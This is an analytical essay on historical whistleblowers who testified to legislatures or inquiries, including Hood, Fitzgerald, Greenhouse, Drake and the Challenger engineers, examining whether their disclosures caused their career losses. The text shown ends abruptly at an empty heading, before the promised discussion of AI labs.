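# Whistleblowers Who Were Right and Lost Their Careers: The Evidence, and What It Means for AI Labs

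## What counts as being right, being heard and being ruined

A whistleblower, or discloser, is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger in their organisation to someone able to act on it. Legislatures and regulators depend on whistleblowers because outsiders rarely see what happens inside an agency or company. In 2009 testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2012), Louis Fisher quoted a congressional study's description of US federal employees as "often the first, and perhaps the only, people to see signs of corruption".

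Some whistleblowers give accurate information, are heard by an official body, and still lose their careers. This can happen because the body that hears the evidence usually doesn't control the witness's job. A committee can summon a witness, publish the evidence and act on it, but the employer still decides whether the witness keeps the job.

John Hood, the stationmaster at Montgomery on the Cambrian Railway in Wales, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee in July 1891 on the long hours of railway workers. Three weeks later the directors dismissed him, with a month's wages and a month to leave the company's house. The committee investigated, and in April 1892 the Commons called three directors and the manager to answer for the dismissal. According to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, members resolved by 349 votes to 70 that the four men had breached the privileges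 of the House and that the Speaker should formally admonish them. Members refused, by 274 to 159, to add that the offence would stand until the directors reinstated or compensated Hood. William Gladstone, who led the opposition, warned the House against a decision "which it has no power to enforce".

Members did contribute £200 for Hood, the Auckland Star reported that May in *An Unjust Sentence*. By the end of June, Parliament had passed the *Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892* (Irish Statute Book), which made it an offence to punish such a witness. Power is still divided in the same way. *Caught Between Conscience & Career* (Devine, Jones and colleagues), a guide from three American whistleblower organisations, warns that no individual member of Congress has direct authority over a government agency. An inspector general, the watchdog inside an agency, can confirm a disclosure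 and still be unable to make the agency correct the problem. As recently as March 2025, *Congress to Introduce Historical Whistleblower Protections For Federal Employees* (Orr, 2025) welcomed a bill to give federal employees enforceable remedies when their agencies punish them for talking to Congress.

### Four conditions

A case fits this pattern if it meets four conditions: the disclosure was accurate in substance; a legislature, regulator or official inquiry received it; the whistleblower suffered career loss; and the disclosure caused that loss. Each condition needs its own evidence. Hood's case is a useful test because the evidence is not clear-cut.

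Accuracy in substance means that the central claim was correct, even if some details were wrong. Vindication, the later confirmation of that claim by an audit, inquiry, court or event, establishes it. Hood told the committee that a porter had worked 44 hours at a stretch before an accident in 1887, and that the track there was rotten. One committee member answered that the pay sheet, which Hood had initialled, showed a second man sharing those nights, and that a government inspector had blamed the porter and not the track. Nobody settled the pay sheet dispute. But other Cambrian witnesses described shifts of 36 to 40 hours, and the committee's final report, quoted in Hansard for 16 June 1892, attributed the railway's long hours to mismanagement. Hood was right about the general problem of long hours, though he may have been wrong about those particular nights.

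A disclosure counts as received if a legislature, regulator or official inquiry took it in, on the record or in a documented investigation. A transcript or case file is enough to show this. Hood's evidence counts even though George Trevelyan, who sat on the committee, recalled that members gave it little thought and hardly questioned Hood. An unanswered letter to a legislator would not count. Congressional offices have no obligation to work with whistleblowers, according to *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress*, guidance from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises the US House of Representatives on such cases.

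Retaliation is harm done to a discloser because of the disclosure. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds lists forms that range from poor evaluations and ostracism to dismissal and smears that shut a person out of a field. Many of these do not end a career. Career loss is lasting, involuntary removal from a post or profession. A dismissal letter or revoked licence can show the removal, but it takes a work history over several years to show that it lasted. Personnel files can also mislead about whether a person chose to leave. Devine and colleagues note that when a whistleblower wins a retaliation complaint, the agency often pays the person to leave, which may look like an ordinary resignation on paper.

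Hood lost his job on a railway where he had worked for more than 20 years. By the time of the debate he had found work as an agent for a Liberal Unionist organisation, though one member doubted the job was permanent, with a general election close. He had an income, but his railway career had ended, at least for the time being.

Causation is usually the hardest condition to establish. The test is whether the person would have kept the job by staying silent. Relevant evidence includes the timing, the employer's internal papers, any change in the reasons given, and the treatment of colleagues who had the same faults but said nothing. The day before Hood testified, he won a company prize for his well-kept station. On about the same day, the manager sent for the papers on a two-year-old dispute over a hamper and 1s. 7d. The directors gave no reason when they dismissed him, but later cited the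 pay sheet, which they had examined only after he testified.

The committee found that the directors had dismissed Hood "mainly in consequence of charges arising out of the evidence" (Hansard, 5 April 1892). Its chairman, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, relied heavily on that wording to argue that punishing a man for testifying was different from punishing misconduct that his testimony had revealed. Sir Joseph Pease, also on the committee, thought the irregularities deserved discharge in any case, though he would have moved Hood to another station instead. These are serious arguments about whether the company was entitled to dismiss Hood. They do less to settle whether he lost his job because he testified, since it is hard to see why anyone would have gone back through pay sheets from 1887 if he had not given evidence.

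An invented example shows how a case can meet the other three conditions and fail on cause. A chemist at a water company tells a parliamentary committee that managers have been falsifying lead readings. A year later an audit confirms it. By then the chemist has lost the job, found no other laboratory job within reach, and left the profession for good. But the chemist would have lost that career anyway, because the board had voted to close the laboratory four months before the chemist spoke to anyone. The 39 colleagues who said nothing lost their jobs on the same day and on the same terms.

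### The path of a disclosure

Whistleblowers usually go first to their immediate superior, then to higher management, then to an internal channel such as audit, compliance or a hotline, and then to a regulator. Some skip stages, and only a few go on to a legislature or the press.

Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, traced this path in the records of a British advice line for whistleblowers. Of 1,000 callers, 868 had already raised their concern with somebody, 484 had tried at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times. On the first attempt, 52% went to their line manager and 22% to higher management. On the second, more went to higher management (33%) than to their line manager (14%). Of the 1,516 attempts in total, 80.7% stayed inside the organisation, 16.6% went outside and 2.7% went to a union.

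Most people who used a confidential internal channel had already told a manager, so somebody in charge could work out who had prompted the investigation. Telling a manager first also makes it harder to establish what caused a later dismissal. By the time a person reaches a regulator or a committee, relations at work may have been deteriorating for months, and a dismissal that follows the testimony may complete a punishment that began with the first complaint to a superior. The person has still lost a career for disclosing, but showing that the testimony itself caused the loss requires evidence of how the employer was treating them beforehand.

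### Testimony and confidential tips

A person can give a legislature the same facts in a confidential tip or in testimony under oath, but the risks to them are very different. The recipient of a tip may know the source while the employer does not. A House rule, reproduced in the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Maintaining Confidentiality*, forbids members and staff from deliberately making a whistleblower's identity public. The *Sample Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy* for congressional offices notes limited exceptions, including when the whistleblower consents in writing beforehand. The Ombuds also advises people to agree on the level of confidentiality with each office they deal with.

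Confidentiality can fail even when nobody discloses the whistleblower's name. Devine and colleagues describe the case of Diem-Thi Le, an auditor at the US Defense Contract Audit Agency, who in 2005 told the Defense Department's inspector general in confidence about flawed audits. Investigators then wrote to her supervisor asking about ten audits. Le had worked on six of them, and no other auditor below supervisor level had worked on more than two. A supervisor later said it was "relatively easy to connect the dots", and Le's performance reviews fell sharply.

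When a whistleblower testifies publicly, they speak under their own name and the employer can read the transcript. The witness also has little room to soften the account, since lying to an official inquiry carries its own penalties. The Cambrian's manager put Hood's evidence before the board. When Hood asked for a rehearing, the directors went through his answers with him at a meeting in Crewe and told him to justify them, sometimes with several directors talking at once. By the end, he said he regretted going before the committee at all. Employers can react faster now. Orr (2009), writing for the National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, reported that within hours of testifying to a House committee, Bunnatine Greenhouse of the US Army Corps of Engineers received an email from the Corps' chief of staff demanding to approve any future testimony in advance.

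One advantage of testifying openly is that the witness can later prove when the disclosure was made and that the employer knew about it. An employee who tipped off a regulator in secret may struggle to prove either.

### Leakers, resigning critics and routine bad news

Three kinds of people resemble the discloser but need separate treatment. The first is a leaker, who passes non-public material to the press or the public without permission, often anonymously. Some writers count this as whistleblowing, and one definition quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* requires release "outside the normal channels". A leak on its own is not a received disclosure, but it becomes one if a committee later takes the leaker's evidence.

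A resigning critic leaves by choice and then objects in public. Resigning is not itself career loss, however much the critic gives up, but a critic may have suffered career loss if the industry then refuses to hire them.

Officials who report bad news as part of the job are harder to classify. Most critical reports by auditors and safety inspectors are ordinary work. Le conducted audits as part of her job, but she made a disclosure when she told the inspector general that her own agency's audits were flawed. People in such posts may not notice when they go from routine reporting to disclosure. Devine and colleagues remark that employees often believe they are just doing their jobs until management starts treating them as an enemy.

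### Why famous cases cannot show how common the outcome is

A base rate is the share of all disclosers, including those nobody has heard of, who suffer a given outcome. Hood's committee provides a rough one for reprisals. Hicks Beach told the Commons that more than 30 railway workers had given evidence, the great majority of them contradicting their own companies. Four cases led to allegations of reprisal, and the committee found one of them proved. The proven rate among those who testified was therefore about one in thirty, lower than a reader who knew only about Hood might expect. That figure is a minimum because it leaves out reprisals that the men did not complain of, that came later, or that the committee could not prove. Hicks Beach was also defending the companies when he cited these numbers.

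Selection bias arises when cases enter a sample because of the outcome under study. Suppose that 1,000 people make disclosures and 50 of them lose their careers, a base rate of 5%. Journalists cover 20 of those 50, because a lost career is newsworthy, and only 2 of the other 950. Of the 22 people who become famous, 20 have lost their careers, or 91%. If 500 of the 1,000 had lost their careers and journalists had covered the same proportion of each group, the figure would be a little over 99%. A tenfold difference in the real risk barely changes what the public sees, so nobody can work out the base rate from the well-known cases.

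The definition of "whistleblower" can introduce the bias. De Maria's definition, in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, requires that the whistleblower "suffers accordingly" as a result of the disclosure, so everyone who meets it has suffered. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds applies the word "regardless of whether subsequent retaliation occurs", and only a definition of that kind makes it possible to measure how often whistleblowers suffer.

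Where researchers look also skews the evidence. Vandekerckhove and Phillips say their sample probably leans towards failure, since a person whose employer fixed the problem without reprisals has no reason to ring an advice line. They believe the distortion is more severe in samples built from court records or media reports. Samples can also miss some losses, for instance when an employer discredits a discloser so thoroughly that no inquiry follows and the discloser is never vindicated.

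Whistleblowers' accounts are harder to verify in larger samples. Vandekerckhove and Phillips could not tell which of their 868 callers were right about the wrongdoing, and they doubt that researchers ever could. An official inquiry can spend months establishing whether one stationmaster told the truth and why he lost his post. A survey of thousands of employees comes much closer to a base rate for retaliation, but researchers generally have to take the respondents' word on both questions.

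## Case histories: government employees who informed legislators and inspectors

Some of the fullest records of what happens after a disclosure concern US government employees, because their disputes produce hearing transcripts, personnel papers and court judgments. Readers can use these documents to check each of the four conditions separately, and the results are often less clear-cut than the famous version of the story.

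### Ernest Fitzgerald and the C-5A

Ernest Fitzgerald joined the Air Force as a civilian cost analyst in 1965. On 13 November 1968 he testified to a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Economic Committee about the C-5A, a transport plane that Lockheed was building. Press reports had put the cost of 120 planes at nearly $5 billion, up from $3 billion, and Senator William Proxmire asked whether the overrun was $2 billion. Fitzgerald first gave the answer the Pentagon had approved, according to *A Tribute to Pentagon Whistleblower Ernie Fitzgerald*, an admiring obituary from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He then told Proxmire that the figure "could be approximately right".

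The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) describes how the Air Force then removed Fitzgerald. By 6 January 1969, less than eight weeks after the hearing, Air Force staff had written a memo to the outgoing secretary, Harold Brown, listing three ways to remove him. Robert Seamans, who succeeded Brown under President Nixon, used one of them, a "reduction in force", which is a reorganisation that abolishes posts. The Air Force announced the cut in November 1969 as an economy measure, and Fitzgerald's job ended on 5 January 1970.

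Patrick Buchanan, a White House aide, advised President Nixon that the Air Force was firing "a good public servant", and Nixon asked his chief of staff to find Fitzgerald another post. Budget officials resisted, partly because they suspected that Fitzgerald talked too freely to friends in Congress. On 20 January 1970 another aide, Alexander Butterfield, wrote that Fitzgerald was a top-notch cost expert but deserved "very low marks in loyalty". His advice was to "let him bleed, for a while at least". The Court found no evidence that the White House tried to re-employ Fitzgerald after that.

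Fitzgerald complained to the Civil Service Commission, which then heard appeals from federal employees, and won a court order to hold the hearings in public. Seamans denied any retaliation but admitted receiving "some advice" from the White House, and refused to say what it was. In September 1973, after more than 4,000 pages of testimony, the Commission's examiner ruled that the economy measure was a pretext and that the Air Force had abolished the job for "reasons purely personal to" Fitzgerald, which the rules did not allow. But the examiner also held that the evidence did not support Fitzgerald's claim that the Air Force had retaliated for his testimony to Congress. In the examiner's view, Fitzgerald's superiors were dissatisfied with his work and complained that he was not a "team player".

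That ruling deserves weight, but the distinction is hard to maintain. The examiner also found that top Air Force officials regarded Fitzgerald as Proxmire's man, and nobody disputed that the testimony had embarrassed and angered the Defense Department. The memo on how to remove him was written within weeks of the testimony. Fitzgerald would probably have kept his job if he had stuck to the approved answer.

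Nixon's words are weaker evidence than they seem. On 31 January 1973 he told reporters that he had personally approved the dismissal, and on a White House tape from that day, quoted by POGO, he said "get rid of that son of a bitch". But later that day, after an aide corrected him on several details, he decided he had been thinking of someone else, and the press office withdrew the statement.

The Commission ordered the Air Force to take Fitzgerald back with back pay, which POGO puts at $80,000. The career chronology in the U.S. Air Force's *A. Ernest Fitzgerald* shows that he returned in 1973 as deputy for productivity management, which he didn't consider equivalent to his old post. He sued again, and under a settlement he regained his original job on 21 June 1982, more than twelve years after losing it. Three days later the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that nobody can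 sue a former President for damages over official acts. Nixon had already paid Fitzgerald $142,000 under an agreement that limited the stakes of the case.

Fitzgerald plainly meets the conditions of accuracy and receipt. The Commission rejected his claim of retaliation but still said he had "revealed the C-5A cost overrun", and the hearing transcript records the disclosure. Whether he meets the condition of career loss depends on the date used. In 1981 he had been out of his post for eleven years, but he returned to it in 1982 and held it until he retired, in March 2006 according to the U.S. Air Force.

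### Bunnatine Greenhouse and the Iraq oil contract

Bunnatine Greenhouse became the top civilian contracting official of the US Army Corps of Engineers in 1997. Early in 2003 the Corps prepared to give Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR) a contract worth up to $7 billion to restore Iraq's oil industry. KBR was a subsidiary of Halliburton, an oil services company that Vice President Dick Cheney had once run.

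Greenhouse (2005) described her objections to the contract in *An Oversight Hearing on Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in U.S. Government Contracting*. The contract would run for two years without competition, with an option for three more. KBR had also written the contingency plan for the work, so it would in effect define a reasonable price and then charge it. Contracting offices normally exclude a company that prepares cost estimates from the contract that follows. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also kept control of the award after delegating the job to the Army. With war about to begin, Greenhouse signed the approval but wrote beside her signature that a term longer than one year could suggest there was no strong intent to allow competition. She wrote on the original document because, in her experience, a separate memo might "inexplicably be lost".

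In December 2003 the Defense Contract Audit Agency concluded in a draft report that KBR had overcharged by $61 million for fuel. A week later the Corps' commander waived KBR's duty to supply cost data for that fuel. Greenhouse testified that the waiver needed her approval, but that nobody had shown it to her and she learned of it from the press.

On 6 October 2004, more than eight months before she testified, the Corps notified her that it would remove her from her post and from the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career federal officials. This timing bears on whether her testimony caused her removal. After the notice, she asked the Army and members of Congress for an investigation, and the Army promised to suspend any action until it had "a sufficient record" on her allegations. She testified on 27 June 2005, three days after the Corps' acting general counsel told her that appearing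 before senators would not be in her best interest.

Greenhouse (2005) told an oversight hearing that, on that same day, the Army's inspector general forwarded the Corps commander's request to remove her to the secretary of the Army. The secretary approved the request three weeks later, and her removal took effect on 27 August. The Corps cut her pay by more than $2,400 a year and barred her from returning to the senior service. By mid-September, she testified, the Defense Department's inspector general had still not interviewed her.

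The Corps' commander, Lieutenant General Carl Strock, wrote that her demotion was "based on her performance and not in retaliation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Demand Probe of Demotion*. A Corps report faulted her for "merely passing judgment on matters presented to her" instead of collaborating with other leaders, and officials complained that she was not a team player and that she wrote by hand on official contracting documents. The complaint about handwriting weakens the Corps' defence, because the best-known thing she wrote by hand was her objection to the KBR contract. Her supervisors had earlier rated her at or near the top of the scale three years in a row, according to New America's *The Personal Cost of Whistleblowing* (2019).

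Greenhouse also attributed her treatment to discrimination, and had filed a complaint in 2002, before the KBR contract existed. Joe Ballard, the retired general who had appointed her, said in a deposition that her race and sex had contributed to her treatment, and New America reports that her reviews turned soon after a discrimination complaint. Some colleagues said that she had been having trouble in the job. Discrimination, poor performance and her whistleblowing are all plausible causes of her demotion. The October 2004 notice rules out her testimony as the reason the Corps decided to demote her, and her earlier objections inside the Corps are a more likely reason. The testimony may explain why the Army stopped waiting for the investigation it had promised.

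Official findings supported only some of her claims. The auditors' $61 million finding supported her concern about KBR's prices. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the oil contract itself had been properly awarded, and the Corps cited that conclusion in its defence. Her central complaint, about the award, was therefore never officially confirmed as clearly as Fitzgerald's figure was.

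The Senate Democratic Policy Committee, which heard her evidence in 2005, was an arm of one party and not a regular Senate committee. According to New America, no other congressional body had shown interest. The referral to the Defense Department's inspector general is a stronger reason to count her disclosure as received, and on 14 May 2009 she testified to a regular committee, House Oversight, about a bill to protect whistleblowers.

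According to Orr, the Corps emailed her that afternoon to demand that she get advance approval for her testimony from both her chain of command and the White House budget office. She had testified on unpaid leave and in a personal capacity. This account comes from an organisation whose president, Michael Kohn, was also her lawyer. If it is accurate, the Corps was trying to control what she told Congress, but she did not lose a job through the email because the Corps had already removed her from the position that mattered.

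Greenhouse retired on 22 July 2011 and days later reached a $970,000 settlement covering lost wages, damages and legal fees. *Demoted Army Corps Whistleblower Wins $1M Payout* (Ryan, 2011) reported the settlement from a whistleblower group's announcement. She never regained her post or rank, and later taught mathematics at a community college. She had stayed on the government payroll for six years after the demotion, so a researcher who counted only dismissals would miss her case.

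### The ThinThread complainants and Thomas Drake

Around 2000 a small team at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, built a program called ThinThread. The team, led by the mathematician William Binney, designed it to process internet traffic while discarding the communications of innocent Americans. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, rejected it in favour of Trailblazer, a more expensive system from an outside contractor.

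Binney and colleagues took their objections privately to the House Intelligence Committee and, when that achieved nothing, to the Defense Department's inspector general. The inspector general's investigation confirmed their allegations, according to Pat Eddington's *When CIA and NSA Workers Blow the Whistle, Congress Plays Deaf*. Eddington is sympathetic to them, having left the CIA after his own dispute over soldiers' exposure to chemical agents in the 1991 Gulf War. But he had read the inspector general's report, which was still almost entirely classified when he wrote.

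The FBI later suspected everyone who had signed the complaint of leaking classified information. Agents searched their homes in July 2007, during an inquiry into a December 2005 New York Times story about warrantless surveillance. Prosecutors charged none of them. The complaint did not end the NSA careers of Binney and two other signatories, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, because they had retired from the agency in 2001, before they complained. But the investigation was frightening, and they lost the security clearances that their later work depended on.

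Thomas Drake, a senior NSA manager who supported ThinThread, had not signed the complaint but gave evidence to the inspector general's investigators. He was still at the agency, and he lost far more than those who signed it. FBI agents searched his house in November 2007, and he left the NSA the following year. In April 2010 a federal grand jury in Maryland indicted him on ten counts, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents. In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten counts, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer. The judge, Richard Bennett, sentenced Drake, who was by then working in an Apple store, to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. He also rebuked the government for taking more than two years after the search to indict him.

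The Justice Department said it prosecuted Drake for mishandling secrets, not for helping an inspector general. This explanation has some merit, because Drake had also been in contact with a Baltimore Sun reporter who wrote about waste at the NSA, though he maintained that he gave the reporter nothing classified. The government could therefore say it was punishing him for his dealings with the press.

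But the government's case about secrets collapsed before trial. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, alleged that colleagues there had improperly revealed Drake's role to the Justice Department and destroyed records that might have helped the defence. If Crane was right, the complaint helped to put Drake under suspicion. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates reprisals, opened an inquiry, which Eddington described as still open. Drake's case meets the conditions of accuracy, receipt and career loss, but the evidence supports only a strong suspicion that the complaint caused the loss.

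### Shinseki, Graham and Reuveni

General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, is probably the most quoted example of an official who told Congress the truth and suffered for it. On 25 February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Senator Carl Levin asked him how many troops an occupation would need. Shinseki answered "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told a House committee that such estimates were "wildly off the mark", arguing that keeping the peace should not take more troops than winning the war. In November 2006 General John Abizaid, who then commanded US forces in the region, told senators that Shinseki had been right that a larger force was needed.

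Wolfowitz's public rebuke did not end Shinseki's career, though it may well have taught other officers a lesson. Shinseki retired in June 2003, at the end of the standard four-year term for Army chiefs, which he had begun in June 1999. The Washington Post had reported in April 2002 that the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had already picked a successor. Naming a replacement so early weakened Shinseki and reflected real hostility between the two men, but it came ten months before the testimony. Shinseki would have left the post on about the same date if Levin had never asked the question. In 2009 he joined President Obama's cabinet as secretary of veterans affairs.

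David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is a different kind of exception. On 18 November 2004 he told the Senate Finance Committee that Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, had probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, and that the FDA could not protect the country from another such drug. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx seven weeks earlier, after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. In early 2005 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published the study behind his warning, which estimated 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

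FDA officials replied that Graham's views were not the agency's and that he had bypassed its normal scientific review. The Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower organisation that was advising him, said that anonymous callers who tried to discredit him had turned out to be FDA managers, which would be retaliation if true. But Graham kept his post and was still publishing drug safety research from the FDA more than a decade later. The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, had publicly warned the agency not to punish him, and dismissing him amid the Vioxx scandal would have hurt the agency. We can't tell from one case whether he needed protection or, if he did, which of these provided it.

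On 4 April 2025, Erez Reuveni, who had worked at the Justice Department for nearly fifteen years, appeared in a Maryland federal court to defend the deportation of Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador. He told the judge that the government should not have removed Abrego Garcia. The department put him on leave the next day and dismissed him on 11 April. Attorney General Pam Bondi said that department lawyers must argue zealously for the United States, and the department accused him of failing to follow instructions. His concession was correct. On 10 April, the Supreme Court noted that the government itself had acknowledged that a court order forbade the removal, which made it illegal.

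Reuveni made his disclosure to the Senate on 24 June, ten weeks after his dismissal. He wrote that Emil Bove, a senior department official, had told lawyers in March that they might have to defy court orders blocking deportation flights. Bove denied advising anyone to violate an order, and the department's leaders called Reuveni a disgruntled former employee. In July, Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee published messages and emails that supported parts of his account. The Senate nonetheless confirmed Bove as a federal appeals judge that month.

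Reuveni was dismissed in April and made his disclosure in June, so the disclosure cannot have caused the dismissal, whether or not his claims about Bove are true. He says that he also objected inside the department before he was dismissed, and either those objections or his candour in court may have led to his dismissal. He would then still have been punished for telling the truth, but to a judge or a superior rather than to a legislature.

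| Person | Accurate | Received | Career loss | Caused by the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Yes | Yes | For twelve years | Probably, though the Civil Service Commission disagreed |
| Greenhouse | In part | Yes | Yes, post and rank | Probably by her internal objections; the testimony came later |
| Binney, Wiebe and Loomis | Yes, on Eddington's account | Yes | Not from the NSA | They had already retired |
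| Drake | Yes, on Eddington's account | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Shinseki | Broadly | Yes | No | No |
| Graham | Broadly | Yes | No | No loss to explain |
| Reuveni | On the deportation, yes; on Bove, disputed | Yes | Yes, his post | Not by the Senate disclosure |

### Sequence, motive and frequency

How soon a removal follows testimony is a poor guide to whether the testimony caused it. Internal papers suggest that Fitzgerald's removal was the clearer reprisal for testimony, even though Greenhouse's came much sooner. The Army approved her removal three weeks after she testified, but the Corps had tried to remove her long before the hearing. Air Force staff began listing ways to remove Fitzgerald soon after he testified, though he stayed in his job for almost fourteen months.

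Those papers also show how an employer can punish a disclosure without mentioning it. The Air Force abolished a post, the Corps relied on performance reviews, and federal investigators treated the NSA complainants as suspected leakers. An agency may have good reason to use any of these ordinary powers. In 1973 and again in 2005, officials complained that the whistleblower was not a team player. They may have been sincere, but an official who tells Congress that the team has the costs wrong will usually look disloyal to the team. When a tribunal asks whether the motive was "personal" or retaliatory, both words may describe the same resentment.

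Evidence of motive tends to emerge late. Fitzgerald had been out of his job for three years when the Butterfield memo became public. If he had given up in 1971, the record would contain only a budget cut and his claim that it was aimed at him. Detailed histories are therefore more likely to exist for people with unusual stamina, good lawyers or allies in Congress.

These cases don't show how often whistleblowers lose their careers. At a June 2015 hearing, published in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Blowing the Whistle on Retaliation* (2016), the chairman, Ron Johnson, said that contacting Congress was probably the greatest risk a whistleblower could take. He based this on testimony from a whistleblowers' advocate, not on a count. More than 130 whistleblowers had contacted his office, and four of them, chosen to illustrate retaliation, testified that day.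 Senator Tom Carper pointed out that investigators had not yet fully substantiated their claims and that the committee had not heard from the agencies.

The same hearing also included cases that ended better for the whistleblowers. Carper described how staff at the military mortuary in Dover, Delaware, suffered reprisals after reporting mismanagement, and how an Office of Special Counsel investigation then led to their reinstatement and to discipline for their superiors. Johnson recalled a border agent, Chris Cabrera, whose agency scheduled an internal affairs hearing for him about two months after he had contradicted it before the committee. The agency cancelled that hearing the same day Johnson raised the matter in public. Fitzgerald took his documents to more than 50 hearings on Capitol Hill, by POGO's count, and lost his job because of the one that made him famous.

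## Case histories: engineers and company insiders who informed public inquiries

A legislature may have some influence over a private employer that depends on government contracts. The cases of two engineers who opposed the same space shuttle launch show how much difference that influence can make.

### Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald

Boisjoly and McDonald worked for Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the shuttle's booster rockets. Each booster was made of segments, with two rubber O-rings at every joint to keep hot gas from escaping. Gas had leaked past the inner ring on earlier flights. Six months before the Challenger disaster, Boisjoly warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" (Michigan Public, 2026).

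On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of an earlier flight on which the O-rings had stiffened. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers. McDonald, who ran the booster programme and was in Florida for the launch, refused to sign the approval, so his supervisor signed it. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

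President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. At a closed hearing twelve days after the accident, a NASA official told the commission that Thiokol had some concerns but had approved the launch. According to Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021), McDonald stood up at the back of the room and said that the company had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) reported that the commission's executive director later called this "the turning point".

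In his account, *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly writes that he gave a commission member a packet of memos and activity reports in February, and that this annoyed Thiokol's lawyer. On 25 February he contradicted the company's general manager in public testimony.

The commission confirmed what both men had said. It found that a booster joint had failed, that the design was too sensitive to temperature, and that the officials who made the final decision had not known that the engineers were still opposed.

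On 2 May the two men told the commission that Thiokol had moved them to jobs with no direct contact with NASA. "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job," McDonald said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. Rogers called the suggestion of retaliation "shocking". Boisjoly wrote that Ed Garrison, the president of Thiokol's aerospace group, had criticized him the evening before the hearing for airing the company's dirty laundry.

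Garrison told the commission that Thiokol had changed many people's duties but demoted nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch* reported that the company also demoted or reassigned executives who had approved the launch, which gives some support to calling the changes a general reorganisation. But Thiokol's chairman, Charles Locke, later explained that the company had wanted to avoid friction between McDonald and NASA after McDonald's harsh remarks about the agency during the investigation, and that it had similar worries about Boisjoly. Even by Locke's account, their evidence led to the transfers, though the company did not mean them as punishment.

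Within days, more than 30 Democratic senators signed a letter of protest. NASA's inspector general opened an investigation. Locke made matters worse by telling a newspaper that things would change once the commission had reported, because the company did not pay people to "wander around the country gossiping" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*). Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution to bar Thiokol from NASA contracts. The U.S. Army's *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster* states that both chambers passed it, but Michigan Public describes only a threat and says the company gave in to it.

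After that the two careers diverged. Michigan Public and The Salt Lake Tribune both report that Thiokol made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters, which flew successfully from 1988. Boisjoly called the restoration "superficial" and wrote that McDonald got back only his old job and did not really lead the redesign, but press coverage from June 1986 describes McDonald as leading it. McDonald stayed until he retired in 2001, so a later obituary of Boisjoly was wrong, or at least too sweeping, to call McDonald's career "destroyed". But resentment inside the company lasted, and The Salt Lake Tribune reports that in the 1990s he was doing make-work such as assessing the environmental impact of rockets.

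Boisjoly stopped work in July 1986, about a month after he testified to a House committee. He wrote that he could no longer endure the hostility, and he told the company he would not return. Thiokol put him on extended sick leave, and from January 1987 he received disability pay of 60% of his salary, due to end after two years. He said that NASA had tried to blackball him from the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012). He was 48 when he lost his first career, and he spent the next 17 years as a forensic engineer and a lecturer on ethics.

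Boisjoly also sued Morton Thiokol, but Judge David Winder dismissed his claims in *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1988). Federal law made it a crime to retaliate against a witness, but Winder held that it gave the witness no right to sue for damages. He wrote that threatening Boisjoly's job and removing him from an important position was "certainly not desirable behavior", but found it not outrageous enough to count as deliberate infliction of emotional distress.

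### How much the pair can prove

McDonald and Boisjoly make an unusually good comparison because they had the same employer, warned of the same danger, testified to the same commission and had the same senators on their side. Pressure from Congress therefore cannot by itself explain why McDonald stayed and Boisjoly left.

Their rank is one possible explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Reassessment of Role* described McDonald as one of the country's foremost authorities on solid-fuel rockets and Boisjoly as a "journeyman" engineer. Thiokol needed a credible person to lead the redesign, and McDonald had refused to approve the launch. Boisjoly had also given the commission internal papers, which his superiors may have found harder to forgive than testimony. A third engineer, Arnold Thompson, a leading expert on rocket seals, also argued against the launch and testified, but management kept him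 on the failure investigation when it sent Boisjoly home to Utah. This fits the idea that professional standing gave some protection.

Boisjoly's health may also explain why he left rocketry. In his lawsuit, he attributed his post-traumatic stress and depression to both the disaster and the company's conduct. He had predicted the deaths of seven people and failed to prevent them. He might have left even if Thiokol had treated him well, but his description of the months after his testimony makes it likely that the company's hostility contributed.

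The two men differed in at least four ways, and two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most. Their cases do show that giving evidence this damaging to an employer need not end a career at once. Pressure from Congress got the two men's duties restored, but it couldn't make their colleagues willing to work with them.

### Walter Tamosaitis and the Hanford waste plant

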